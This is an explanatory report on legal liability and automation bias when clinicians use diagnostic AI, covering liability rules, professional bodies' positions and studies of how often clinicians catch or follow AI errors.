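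When a hospital weakens a fail-safe, the manufacturer's liability probably depends on whether the manufacturer allowed the change. If the manufacturer provides a setting for the deferral threshold and the hospital lowers it within the permitted range, the manufacturer foresaw the change and will probably remain responsible for the product. If the hospital's engineers bypass the deferral function without permission, the hospital may become the manufacturer of the modified product. The original manufacturer could then argue that the defect arose after the sale and outside its control. In Europe this may be a better defence than pointing to the radiologist's override, because it concerns whether the manufacturer's own product was defective.

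### Dividing a loss of 1 million

Suppose the missed bleed costs the patient 1 million, in dollars or euros, and a court finds the AI defective, attributing 70% of the fault to the radiologist and 30% to the manufacturer. The amount the manufacturer finally pays depends on the liability rule and on whether the radiologist's side, including any insurer, can pay its share. The last two columns of the table assume the radiologist's side can pay only 200,000. If the rule allows it, the patient collects the full amount from the manufacturer, which then tries to recover the radiologist's share.

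| Rule | Most the patient can collect from the manufacturer | Manufacturer's final cost if the radiologist's side can pay | Manufacturer's final cost if it can pay only 200,000 | Patient's total if it can pay only 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | 300,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 | 500,000 |
| Joint and several liability | 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 800,000 | 1,000,000 |
| EU directive, with recourse | 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 800,000 | 1,000,000 |
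| EU directive, without recourse | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Under several liability, the patient bears the risk that one defendant can't pay, while joint and several liability moves that risk to the other defendant. Some American states combine the two rules. In Texas, a defendant generally owes the whole amount only if its share of the responsibility exceeds 50%, so this manufacturer would owe 300,000 while the radiologist could owe the full million.

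In the EU rows, the manufacturer remains liable to the patient for the full amount under Article 13. National law determines whether the manufacturer can then recover 700,000 from the radiologist or the hospital. The directive's own right of recourse covers only other businesses liable under it, such as the maker of a defective component. This would include a hospital that had substantially modified the AI, if the hospital was liable for the same damage.

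Under several liability, the manufacturer saves 100,000 for every ten percentage points of fault it can shift to the radiologist. In Europe, shifting fault does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient and helps only in a later claim for recourse. If the radiologist read the scan with reasonable care and the defective AI still misled them, the manufacturer cannot shift the 70% share and bears the full million under every rule.

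## The view that override leaves clinicians liable for errors they cannot catch

Where each defendant pays only its own share of the damages, a manufacturer pays less if it can shift fault to the radiologist. An override button helps it do so, because it can argue that the radiologist could have rejected the result and didn't. Some doctors and ethicists object that the button is weak evidence of the radiologist's fault. A radiologist can reject "no bleed" on any scan, but nothing on the screen shows which scan to reject. If a court considers only the formal power to override, the radiologist takes the blame for a software error they had little chance of noticing.

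### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little power to prevent the failure. She named this pattern after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense.

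One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots used to supervising automation suddenly had to fly by hand at night with unreliable readings.

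Operators made real mistakes in both accidents. Elish argues that public accounts gave those mistakes too much weight and the system's design too little. A few accidents can't show how common this is, and public blame doesn't always become legal liability. In *Wyeth v. Levine*, the jury held the manufacturer liable despite serious errors by the physician assistant.

Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, apply the idea to medicine. Their example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked cancer treatments for a patient. It was useful only if it could reach conclusions that doctors couldn't, yet an IBM consultant insisted that it just made recommendations. Smith and colleagues think this arrangement is unjust because it assumes that the doctor can tell when the system is wrong. A doctor who doubts a colleague can ask for the reasons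 and check them against the same records, but a doctor using an opaque system may have only its answer.

Suppose an AI is wrong on 5% of yes-or-no questions and a doctor on 10%, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 14% of questions, and the AI is right in about two-thirds of those disagreements. A doctor who knows only these figures should always defer to the AI, and so will never correct its errors. To do better, the doctor needs to know something about the particular case, such as that the scan has thick slices.

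The argument is weaker for head scans, which a radiologist can read unaided. Smith and colleagues accept that adequate explanations from the system would also weaken their case, but they doubt that complex systems will ever provide them, because the explanations will grow too long for a clinician to absorb.

They also answer the objection that liability hardly matters to a clinician whose employer pays the compensation. A lawsuit can still damage the clinician's career and personal life, and a company that never pays for its errors has less reason to fix them. They conclude that clinicians and software companies should share responsibility. Their argument concerns moral responsibility, so a court could accept it and still find that the law puts the loss on one party.

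### Knowing when to trust the AI

Hospitals are adopting AI faster than lawmakers are deciding who is responsible for its mistakes. In *Calibrating AI Reliance* (JAMA Health Forum, 2025), Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers argue that people will meanwhile expect physicians to know when to trust the AI and when to override it. A physician who relies on it too much will follow bad advice, and one who relies on it too little will reject good advice. Guarding against one error makes the other more likely. They call this expectation superhuman and warn that it could cause burnout and even more errors. They want hospitals to help physicians learn how to use AI instead of leaving each of them to work it out alone.

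The article makes an argument about where liability is heading and doesn't measure how often physicians are blamed unfairly. But even a conscientious radiologist would struggle to meet the expectation it describes. A radiologist who accepts an AI's incorrect "no bleed" result may never hear what happened to the patient, especially if the patient goes to another hospital. Without that feedback, the radiologist mostly learns from experience that the AI is right.

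Individual clinicians cannot detect some errors on their own. If an AI misses more bleeds in older women than in other patients, the pattern shows up only when results are compared across many patients. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, opposed a federal anti-discrimination proposal that dealt with this kind of flaw. According to the AMA, the final rule required physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and mitigate discriminatory harm from algorithms. A hospital or manufacturer with pooled records could do that much more easily than a radiologist reading one scan at a time.

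### The framework of Price, Gerke and Cohen

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), law professors Price, Gerke and Cohen analyze when American malpractice law would probably hold a physician liable for following or rejecting an AI's advice. Their analysis depends on whether the advice matches the standard of care, whether it is right for the patient, and whether the physician follows it. They assume that a physician who rejects nonstandard advice gives the standard treatment instead.

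| AI's advice | Right for this patient? | Physician's response | Patient injured? | Physician liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the standard of care | Right | Follows | No | No |
| Within the standard of care | Right | Rejects | Yes | Yes |
| Within the standard of care | Wrong | Follows | Yes | No |
| Within the standard of care | Wrong | Rejects | No | No |
| Outside the standard of care | Right | Follows | No | No |
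| Outside the standard of care | Right | Rejects | Yes | No |
| Outside the standard of care | Wrong | Follows | Yes | Yes |
| Outside the standard of care | Wrong | Rejects | No | No |

In both rows that end in liability, the physician departed from the standard of care and the patient was injured. The AI's advice doesn't change the result in any row, so a physician who gives the usual treatment isn't liable even if the AI disagreed.

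For a physician worried about lawsuits, the best use of AI is therefore to confirm what they would have done anyway. Suppose an AI recommends an unusual treatment for 100 patients. It is right for 80 of them, the usual treatment is right for the other 20, and the wrong treatment always causes an injury. A physician who always follows the AI injures 20 patients and could be liable to all of them, while one who always overrides it injures 80 and is liable to none. Liability law therefore favors the physician who causes more injuries, and it discourages the use of AI where it could improve most on ordinary practice.

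These are predictions. *Digital health technology-specific risks for medical malpractice liability* (Rowland, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2022) calls the framework speculative until courts decide more cases, and mock jurors have disagreed with parts of it. The new malpractice Restatement gives custom less weight, which could also weaken the protection for usual treatment.

Under the framework, liability in the head-scan example depends on what a competent radiologist would have seen. If the AI misses an obvious bleed, a radiologist who accepts its result and sends the patient home falls below the standard of care and is liable. If the bleed was so faint that most competent radiologists would have missed it, the radiologist isn't liable. Likewise, a radiologist who overrides a correct flag is liable if the bleed was obvious, but probably not if other competent radiologists would also have missed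 it.

In principle, malpractice law doesn't hold clinicians liable for errors that no competent clinician could catch. The view is more convincing for errors that a careful reader would find with enough time, but that a tired radiologist with a long queue and a reliable AI will predictably miss. A court may treat such a miss as ordinary carelessness. The patient's expert will also examine the scan knowing that it contains a bleed, which makes the bleed look easier to find than it was.

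### If using AI becomes the standard of care

The results in the table change if competent physicians are expected to use AI. In a 2026 AMA survey reported by the urgent-care journal JUCM, 81% of physicians said they used AI in their professional work, roughly double the 2023 level. Professional work is a broad category, so this doesn't show that most physicians rely on AI for diagnosis. A court would look at what physicians in the particular field do.

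The new standard could require physicians only to consult the AI and then use their own judgment, which would add a duty without removing any existing ones. A radiologist could then be liable for missing a bleed because they didn't use the AI, and could still be liable for accepting a wrong answer if they did.

Alternatively, the standard could require physicians to follow the AI unless they have a specific reason to reject it. Nearly all of its advice would then fall within the standard of care, and the top half of the table would apply. Physicians would not be liable for following wrong advice but would be liable for rejecting correct advice. They could still override the AI, but doing so would be the legally risky choice. A patient injured by wrong advice would have no claim against the physician and would have to seek compensation from the manufacturer or the hospital.

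Physicians have some influence over which standard develops. In AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, Price encourages medical societies to evaluate the algorithms used in their fields. If a radiology society found that a head-scan AI was unreliable on thick slices, its finding could help a radiologist justify overriding the AI on such a scan in court, and would make it harder to excuse one who trusted it.

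### What the American Medical Association wants

The AMA published a liability framework for clinical AI on 29 October 2026 (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). The AMA presented it as a call for clear accountability to protect patients and support responsible innovation. It gives physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy clinical AI distinct responsibilities for preventing harm. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that physicians should not be the only safeguard against these tools' errors, because they have little say in how companies build the tools or how hospitals introduce them. In the framework, the AMA also objects to vendors' indemnity clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

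*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the association went further in November, calling for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. Patients would instead bring claims against the manufacturer or vendor, and possibly against a health system that required the product's use. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

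The AMA's policy goes furthest when physicians are required to use a particular AI product. If a hospital, health system, insurer or technology vendor imposes that requirement and the product makes a harmful error, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible. The association is concerned, for example, about plausible treatment recommendations based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, where the physician may be unable to verify the inputs.

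The physician's protection would depend largely on what "as intended" means. If a head-scan AI's manual tells radiologists to read every scan in full, a radiologist who only glanced at the scan with the missed bleed didn't use the product as intended. The manufacturer writes the manual, so it could narrow the protection with one sentence. Defence lawyers already advise companies to say that a physician should review every result. Radiologists who read the scan in full would keep the protection, but many of them would have a good defence to a malpractice claim without it.

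"Required" is also hard to define. A hospital could leave the AI optional but set a reading target that nobody can meet without it. Smith and colleagues describe similar pressure in Britain. The national body that assesses treatments approves an AI, the hospital buys it, the clinician's insurer expects its use and the patient asks for it. Nobody has ordered the clinician to use the AI, but refusing would be difficult.

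The AMA's position is also in tension with policies it adopted at its annual meeting in June, which say that AI should remain an assistive tool under physician oversight and shouldn't make decisions autonomously. A manufacturer could reply that physicians want to keep the authority to decide but give up the liability that comes with it. The AMA can answer that authority over a decision doesn't enable a physician to detect every flaw in the advice. That answer is convincing for hidden inputs, but less so for a bleed that is plainly visible on the scan.

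Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA told Law360 that principles from the Federation of State Medical Boards would make the physician "solely liable" for harm from AI tools, whereas the AMA believes in shared liability. Cohen, who co-wrote the 2019 framework, was surprised by how heavily the federation emphasized physicians. He suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI badly, and he also pointed to developers.

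### What providers and device makers told the FDA

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups asked the FDA in October to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of medical devices that use generative AI. The agency was taking comments on how to regulate these devices, and the groups argued that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own products. According to Bettelheim, hospitals generally agree that developers and vendors should monitor how the systems perform, because users may struggle to find flaws in an opaque system.

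AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, urged the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating these devices and opposed post-sale monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. The AMA also asked for oversight based on risk, so the two groups could agree on some points. For example, a tool that drafts appointment letters may not need the monitoring that a head-scan AI does. They could still disagree about which products are risky enough to need it.

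An FDA monitoring rule wouldn't by itself decide who compensates a patient, but a patient's lawyer could use the monitoring data, like override logs, as evidence that the manufacturer knew the override was failing. Manufacturers therefore have reason to be wary of monitoring because of liability as well as cost.

Physicians and hospitals each have an interest in how liability is divided. Physicians want more responsibility to fall on vendors and on hospitals that require AI, while hospitals want vendors to do more of the monitoring. Ehrenfeld suggests looking for whoever is best placed to reduce the harm, a test that would divide the work differently. The manufacturer can make the software reject thick-slice scans, the hospital can change the reading targets, and only the radiologist can look at this patient's scan before the patient goes home.

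### Choice and the effect of a legal shield

Defenders of clinician liability say clinicians choose whether to rely on the software. At an AMA panel covered by Medical Economics, a speaker named Curtis said physicians should understand that they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes". Curtis also wanted the law to require developers to disclose what their tools can and can't do, which suggests that the choice is fair only if physicians have that information.

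How free a clinician is to reject the AI's output depends on the task. A radiologist can check it against the scan on the screen, but a doctor may be given a risk score based on records they can't open. A liability rule that treated the two alike would be either too harsh on the doctor or too lenient on the radiologist.

A legal shield could also weaken checking. If a law protected radiologists who accept a wrong result but left them liable for rejecting a correct one, accepting would always be the safer choice for them, even when they had doubts about the scan. The law would give clinicians a financial reason to defer to a machine they may already trust too much.

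Lawmakers could reduce this danger by making protection depend on what the radiologist did. For example, the law could protect a radiologist who recorded a reading before seeing the AI's result and then considered any disagreement. The log would show whether the radiologist had done this, although the hospital would again save little time.

It is hard to know how much clinicians' checking depends on the fear of being sued. Clinicians also care about their patients and can lose their licences, and protecting them from lawsuits needn't change either. Smith and colleagues expect that companies would have more reason to make their systems safe if they shared responsibility. One improvement to the software could protect patients at every hospital that uses it, whereas a threatened lawsuit may make only one radiologist more careful.

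### Where the hospital comes in

Supporters of this view agree with supporters of manufacturer liability that an override button shouldn't excuse a bad design. The two groups disagree about the hospital's liability. A hospital is usually subject to product liability only if it built or modified the AI, but it can make the AI's errors harder to catch without changing the software, by cutting staff or shortening reading times.

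Placing duties on hospitals doesn't necessarily increase what the manufacturer owes. Take the $1 million loss, with 70% of the fault on the radiologist and 30% on the manufacturer, in a state where each defendant pays only its own share. Suppose the jury then learns that the hospital allowed only seconds for each scan, and assigns it 40% of the fault. The manufacturer still owes $300,000 if that 40% comes entirely out of the radiologist's share, but only $100,000 if it comes equally from both shares. A manufacturer might therefore benefit from helping the radiologist prove that the hospital was at fault.

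The change may also matter less to the radiologist's finances than it appears, because a hospital that employs the radiologist usually has to pay for the radiologist's negligence. It matters more to radiologists who work as independent contractors, and to any clinician who wants to avoid a finding of personal fault.

The two views differ most when the product has no defect. Even an AI that is as good as anyone can reasonably make it will miss some bleeds, and under ordinary product liability the manufacturer owes nothing for those misses. If a new law also protected the radiologist, and the hospital had neither required the AI nor used it carelessly, the patient would have nobody to sue. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to make the manufacturer liable even without a defect, which neither American product law nor the EU directive requires.

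## Whether clinicians catch the system's errors

All three views of liability depend on how often clinicians catch an AI's mistakes. If radiologists nearly always notice a false "no bleed", it seems fair to blame the one who didn't, but if most would miss it, the override adds little safety. Researchers study this by recording how clinicians respond to wrong output, either planted or the AI's own. The results vary widely. In one experiment, radiologists followed up to 80% of the wrong advice, while a study of Moscow hospitals found that radiologists there reported every bleed the AI had missed.

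### The knee MRI study

*Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment behind the 45.5% figure that Bauer cites. Forty clinicians each checked the same 200 MRI scans for a ruptured knee ligament twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI's diagnosis on the screen and once without. With the AI, their average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, but they still made 290 errors in 8,000 readings. In 132 of these errors, or 45.5%, the AI was wrong and the clinician had given the right answer without it.

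That percentage is a share of the errors that remained after the AI had removed most of the others, so it sounds worse than it is. With the AI, 833 wrong readings became right and 132 right readings became wrong. A more useful measure is how clinicians did when the AI was wrong, which was in about 9% of readings. In those cases, clinicians who had been right on their own gave up the right answer about a quarter of the time. Across all the readings where the AI was wrong, including scans the clinicians had misread on their own, they ended up right about two-thirds of the time.

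Before the test, the researchers showed the clinicians examples of the AI's mistakes and warned them not to rely on it when its displayed confidence was low. The AI still misled them most often when it displayed a confidence of 25%. All 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them. A radiologist who testifies that the AI's answer made no difference may therefore be sincere but mistaken.

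### Planted errors and natural ones

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. Forty-four physicians diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the physicians received error-free advice, while the other half received advice in which the researchers had planted serious errors on three of the six cases. Diagnostic scores averaged 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points.

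That gap is an average over all six cases, so the loss on the three with errors was probably about twice as large. Because both groups had an AI, the trial shows, unsurprisingly, that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not whether a partly wrong AI is worse than no AI.

An AI's own errors may be harder or easier to spot than planted ones. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, used errors the model made itself. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz, each with a CT or MRI image. One group had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats. They counted a radiologist as following the advice if the radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's. The ranges in the table depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

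| What the radiologist saw | AI correct | Followed wrong advice | Rejected correct advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 25–31% | 10–19% |
| A ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% | 63–80% | 12–25% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% | 6–9% |

The ranked list did worst, although it resembles how doctors normally reason. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so readers stop considering others. If so, the FDA's old insistence on a list of options may have protected patients less than it seemed to.

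A clinician who gives the same wrong answer as the AI might have given it anyway. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The AI produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only 140, so the study could check how often doctors matched the AI's errors without seeing them. When a wrong suggestion was visible, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When a wrong suggestion was hidden, the two still matched in 19 of 47 (40%).

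Hard cases evidently mislead both doctors and AI. Only the difference of about 17 points could be due to seeing the AI's suggestion, and with so few consultations, even that could be chance. An injured patient has the same problem proving causation, because the radiologist might have missed the bleed even without the AI.

Clinicians seem to adopt fewer of the system's errors when errors are rare and experts can check them. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings by pathologists. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 readings, and in 12 of those the pathologist had adopted the AI's error. That is one in ten of the AI's wrong predictions, although pathologists may also have misread some of the other 108 cases for other reasons.

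*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match to the head-scan example. It examined 3,409 head CT scans from routine care at 67 Moscow hospitals, of which 1,101 showed a bleed. Radiologists could consult a commercial AI's results while writing their reports. The AI missed 45 bleeds, all of which the radiologists reported. It also raised 293 false alarms, while the radiologists reported four bleeds that weren't there.

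The study's results strongly favor manufacturers, but they probably overstate how well radiologists catch the AI's errors. Looking at the AI's result was optional, so a radiologist who never opened it could be counted as catching a miss just by reading the scan. The two experts who decided which scans had bleeds could see both the radiologist's report and the AI's result, and may have overlooked bleeds that both had missed. The tools were also new to these radiologists, who may have checked them more carefully than they would after several uneventful years.

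### Who is misled

In the knee study, the AI misled each sports medicine specialist 1.6 times on average over 200 scans and corrected them 4.4 times. It misled trainees 3.1 times and corrected them 15.7 times, and it misled orthopaedic doctors from outside the field 4.5 times and corrected them 36.1 times. The doctors it misled most often were also the ones it helped most, so a hospital that withheld it from inexperienced readers would lose most of the benefit.

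In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) found a larger difference between residents and experienced readers. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without an AI that marks aneurysms (bulges in an artery). Half of the scans had at least one false mark. The three residents rated the falsely marked spots "certainly clear" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. They also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans with the AI, compared with 9 without it. The three most experienced readers rated the spots "certainly clear" equally often with and without the AI.

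The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience gave less protection. The researchers made up the suggestions instead of using a real AI. Twenty-seven radiologists saw ten correct suggestions, which built up their trust, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

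The tasks may explain part of the difference. An aneurysm mark points to a spot that a specialist can inspect, while the mammography suggestion was a grade on a scale of suspicion, which is harder to prove wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another 2026 review, reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to check. On that basis, a false flag should be easier to catch than a false "no bleed", which gives the radiologist no place to look.

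A manufacturer that tests its override only on senior neuroradiologists leaves out the residents who may read scans at night and are more likely to be misled by the system's errors.

### Rejecting correct advice

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians each answer 16 questions alone, then see an AI's answer with its sources and change their own if they wished. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians switched to a wrong answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they were initially right and the AI was wrong. They failed to adopt the correct answer in 61 of the 171 cases where they were initially wrong and the AI was right.

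The physicians rejected about 35% of the AI's good advice and accepted about 35% of its bad advice. Because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong, they lost over three times as many correct answers by rejecting good advice as by accepting bad advice.

In the Moscow study, radiologists missed 12 bleeds, all of which the AI had flagged. Each could be a case of a radiologist wrongly overriding the AI, if the radiologist saw the flag. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, a 2026 study of 3,902 head scans with 176 confirmed bleeds, gives an idea of how many more bleeds correct flags could help radiologists catch. At least one of the algorithms flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed. A second radiologist found 16 of those but missed the other eight.

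Fear of a lawsuit may discourage clinicians from overriding positive findings. Two of the nine radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. Such follow-up would prevent some wrong overrides but also lead to unnecessary scans.

### What an override rate shows

Clinicians often reject hospital alerts. In the warfarin trial, 86% of the ordinary warnings failed to stop the order, and German radiologists rejected 52% of the safety net alerts in breast screening. A high rejection rate looks like alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing warnings because so many are false.

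Overriding a flag may also be the right response. At the hospital described earlier, the Annalise software would produce about 223 flags per 1,000 scans, of which 130 would be false. A radiologist who made no mistakes would override 58% of the flags. If only 20 of the 1,000 scans had a bleed, the software would flag about 19 of those and 141 clear scans, and the same radiologist would override 88%. In Moscow, radiologists' reports contradicted about 300 of the AI's 1,349 flags, or 22%, and about 96% of those contradictions were correct.

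A low override rate could mean that the AI is usually right or that nobody is checking it. To tell the difference, a hospital has to know which overrides were correct. It could have someone who hasn't seen the AI's answers review a sample of cases, including some where clinicians accepted the answer and some where they rejected it.

Without that information, a manufacturer in a lawsuit can present a 90% override rate as proof that radiologists exercise independent judgment, while the patient's lawyer can present the same rate as proof that the design produced too many false alarms.

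Correct overrides also take time. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* cites a study of a head-bleed detector in which median reading time was 1 minute 14 seconds longer when the AI had raised a false alarm. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian note in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026) that radiologists judge such a tool by its burden of false alarms and its fit with their work, as well as its accuracy.

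### When an override reduces errors

Gaube and colleagues point out that human oversight can add errors as well as remove them. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, an AI is wrong in 50. Clinicians review every output, catch 40% of the errors and wrongly reject 3% of the 950 correct outputs. They fix 20 errors but add about 28, so the total rises from 50 to about 58.

To break even, these clinicians would have to catch 57% of the AI's errors, because 28.5 is 57% of 50. If they caught 75%, the total would fall to 41. In general, if the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases and clinicians wrongly reject a share *f* of its correct outputs, override reduces errors only when the catch rate exceeds *f*(1 − *e*)/*e*. The table gives the break-even catch rate for several values of *e* and *f*.

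| AI errors per 1,000 cases | Clinicians reject 1% of correct outputs | They reject 3% | They reject 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 27% | 54% |
| 50 | 19% | 57% | Impossible |
| 20 | 49% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 10 | 99% | Impossible | Impossible |

"Impossible" means that clinicians would add more errors than the AI made, so catching all of the AI's errors wouldn't offset them. As an AI improves, clinicians must override it more selectively, or their overrides start to do harm.

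The clinicians in the knee study caught about two-thirds of the AI's errors and wrongly rejected less than 1% of its correct answers. Per 1,000 readings, the AI alone would have made about 91 errors and the clinicians alone 128, but together they made 36. By contrast, Spitzer and colleagues found that GPT-4 alone was more accurate on the quiz cases than every group of radiologists, including those who used it. The most likely explanation is that the knee readers were good at the task without help, while many of the quiz cases were too hard for readers to tell good advice from bad.

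The formula assumes that a clinician who rejects a wrong answer finds the right one, and that all errors do equal harm. If each AI error instead did five times as much harm as a wrongful rejection, the break-even rate in the first example would drop from 57% to about 11%. That ratio could be realistic if the AI's errors were missed bleeds and the wrongful rejections only led to a second scan, but not for the wrong override, where rejecting the AI's answer leaves the bleed untreated.

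A manufacturer that relies on clinicians to make its product safe needs to know how often they catch the system's errors and how often they reject its correct results. Catching 40% of errors is a less useful safeguard if the same clinicians also reject many correct results.

### Explanations and citations

Manufacturers commonly offer explanations of the AI's output as a remedy for automation bias, but the evidence that they work is mixed. In a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians assessed nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, and a systematically biased AI made their diagnoses less accurate (HealthDay, 2023). Explanations did not significantly reduce the harm, according to MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*.

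In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, while the other two formats brought no statistically clear gain. The researchers' figures only partly support their conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the AI's mistakes. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning (30%) as with the bare diagnosis (25–31%), so most of the reasoning's advantage over the bare diagnosis must come from elsewhere. The AI was right slightly more often in the reasoning format, and radiologists rejected less of its correct advice. When the researchers looked only at cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect, although that analysis left out cases where the reasoning might have mattered most.

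Citations can make wrong advice more persuasive. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians who were right at first kept their answer despite wrong AI advice in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the cited sources supported the advice, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a source did. Physicians also adopted correct advice more often when they thought a source supported it (77% versus 34%). The physicians judged the support themselves, so some may have rated a source as supportive because the AI's answer had already convinced them. The result is still worrying for the FDA's exemption, which relies on clinicians reviewing the basis for a recommendation.

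### Confidence signals and hidden answers

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning signal in a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT, and the researchers had planted errors in the advice for three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with an uncertainty range of about 1 to 14 points.

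This is the clearest benefit from any of the remedies. The trial can't separate the effects of the traffic light and the general accuracy figure. The rating for each case was an average from three other language models, and models may spot planted errors more easily than natural ones. When Fang and colleagues compared six head-scan models, all six were sometimes wrong about the same scan. The light would be green for a scan like that.

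Another remedy is to hide the AI's answer when it is likely to mislead. Wang and colleagues used their data to identify a range of AI scores, covering 16 of the 200 scans, in which the AI misled clinicians more often than it corrected them. They estimated that hiding the AI's answer on those scans would have cut misleading events by 41.7% and corrections by only 3.2%. Total errors would have fallen by 8.6%, from 290 to 265, because clinicians also make mistakes on those scans without the AI. This was a simulation, and the researchers used the same readings to choose the range and to estimate the benefit. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) explores a similar idea, in which a second model withholds predictions that are likely to be poor, with particular attention to patient groups for whom the first model is less accurate.

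### Reading first, training and fewer alerts

There is little evidence that asking clinicians to form their own opinion first protects against the AI's errors. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians all recorded an answer before seeing the AI's, but still abandoned a correct answer in 35% of the cases where the AI wrongly contradicted it. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so the rate might have been higher without this step. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tested both orders. Physicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first or second opinion, but neither order clearly outperformed the AI alone.

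Reading first may also make physicians resist good advice as well as bad, because they have already committed to an answer. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions helped physicians considerably if given before they had formed a hypothesis, but hardly at all afterwards.

The effect of training is hard to assess because the trials lacked untrained comparison groups. In the Pakistani trial, flawed advice lowered physicians' scores even after they had spent 20 hours learning to evaluate AI output critically, though untrained physicians might have done worse. A hospital that relies on an hour of training has little reason to think its clinicians will reliably catch the system's errors.

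Whether showing fewer alerts is worthwhile depends on how clinicians react. In 1,000 scans with 100 bleeds between the skull and the brain, the Annalise software's higher cutoff would reduce false alarms from about 120 to 28 but leave about five more bleeds unflagged. The change is worthwhile for patients with bleeds only if radiologists find the unflagged bleeds themselves or, with fewer false alarms, dismiss fewer correct flags. The software's test results can't show whether they would.

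### From the laboratory to routine practice

Laboratory studies include frequent AI errors so that researchers can count them. The AI was wrong in half of the cases in the Pakistani trial and in 12 of the last 40 mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. A radiologist whose AI wrongly reports "no bleed" once in 280 scans encounters errors far less often. Frequent errors might make participants suspicious, in which case experiments overstate how well clinicians catch errors in practice. But participants also know that no patient will be harmed, so they may check less carefully than they would at work.

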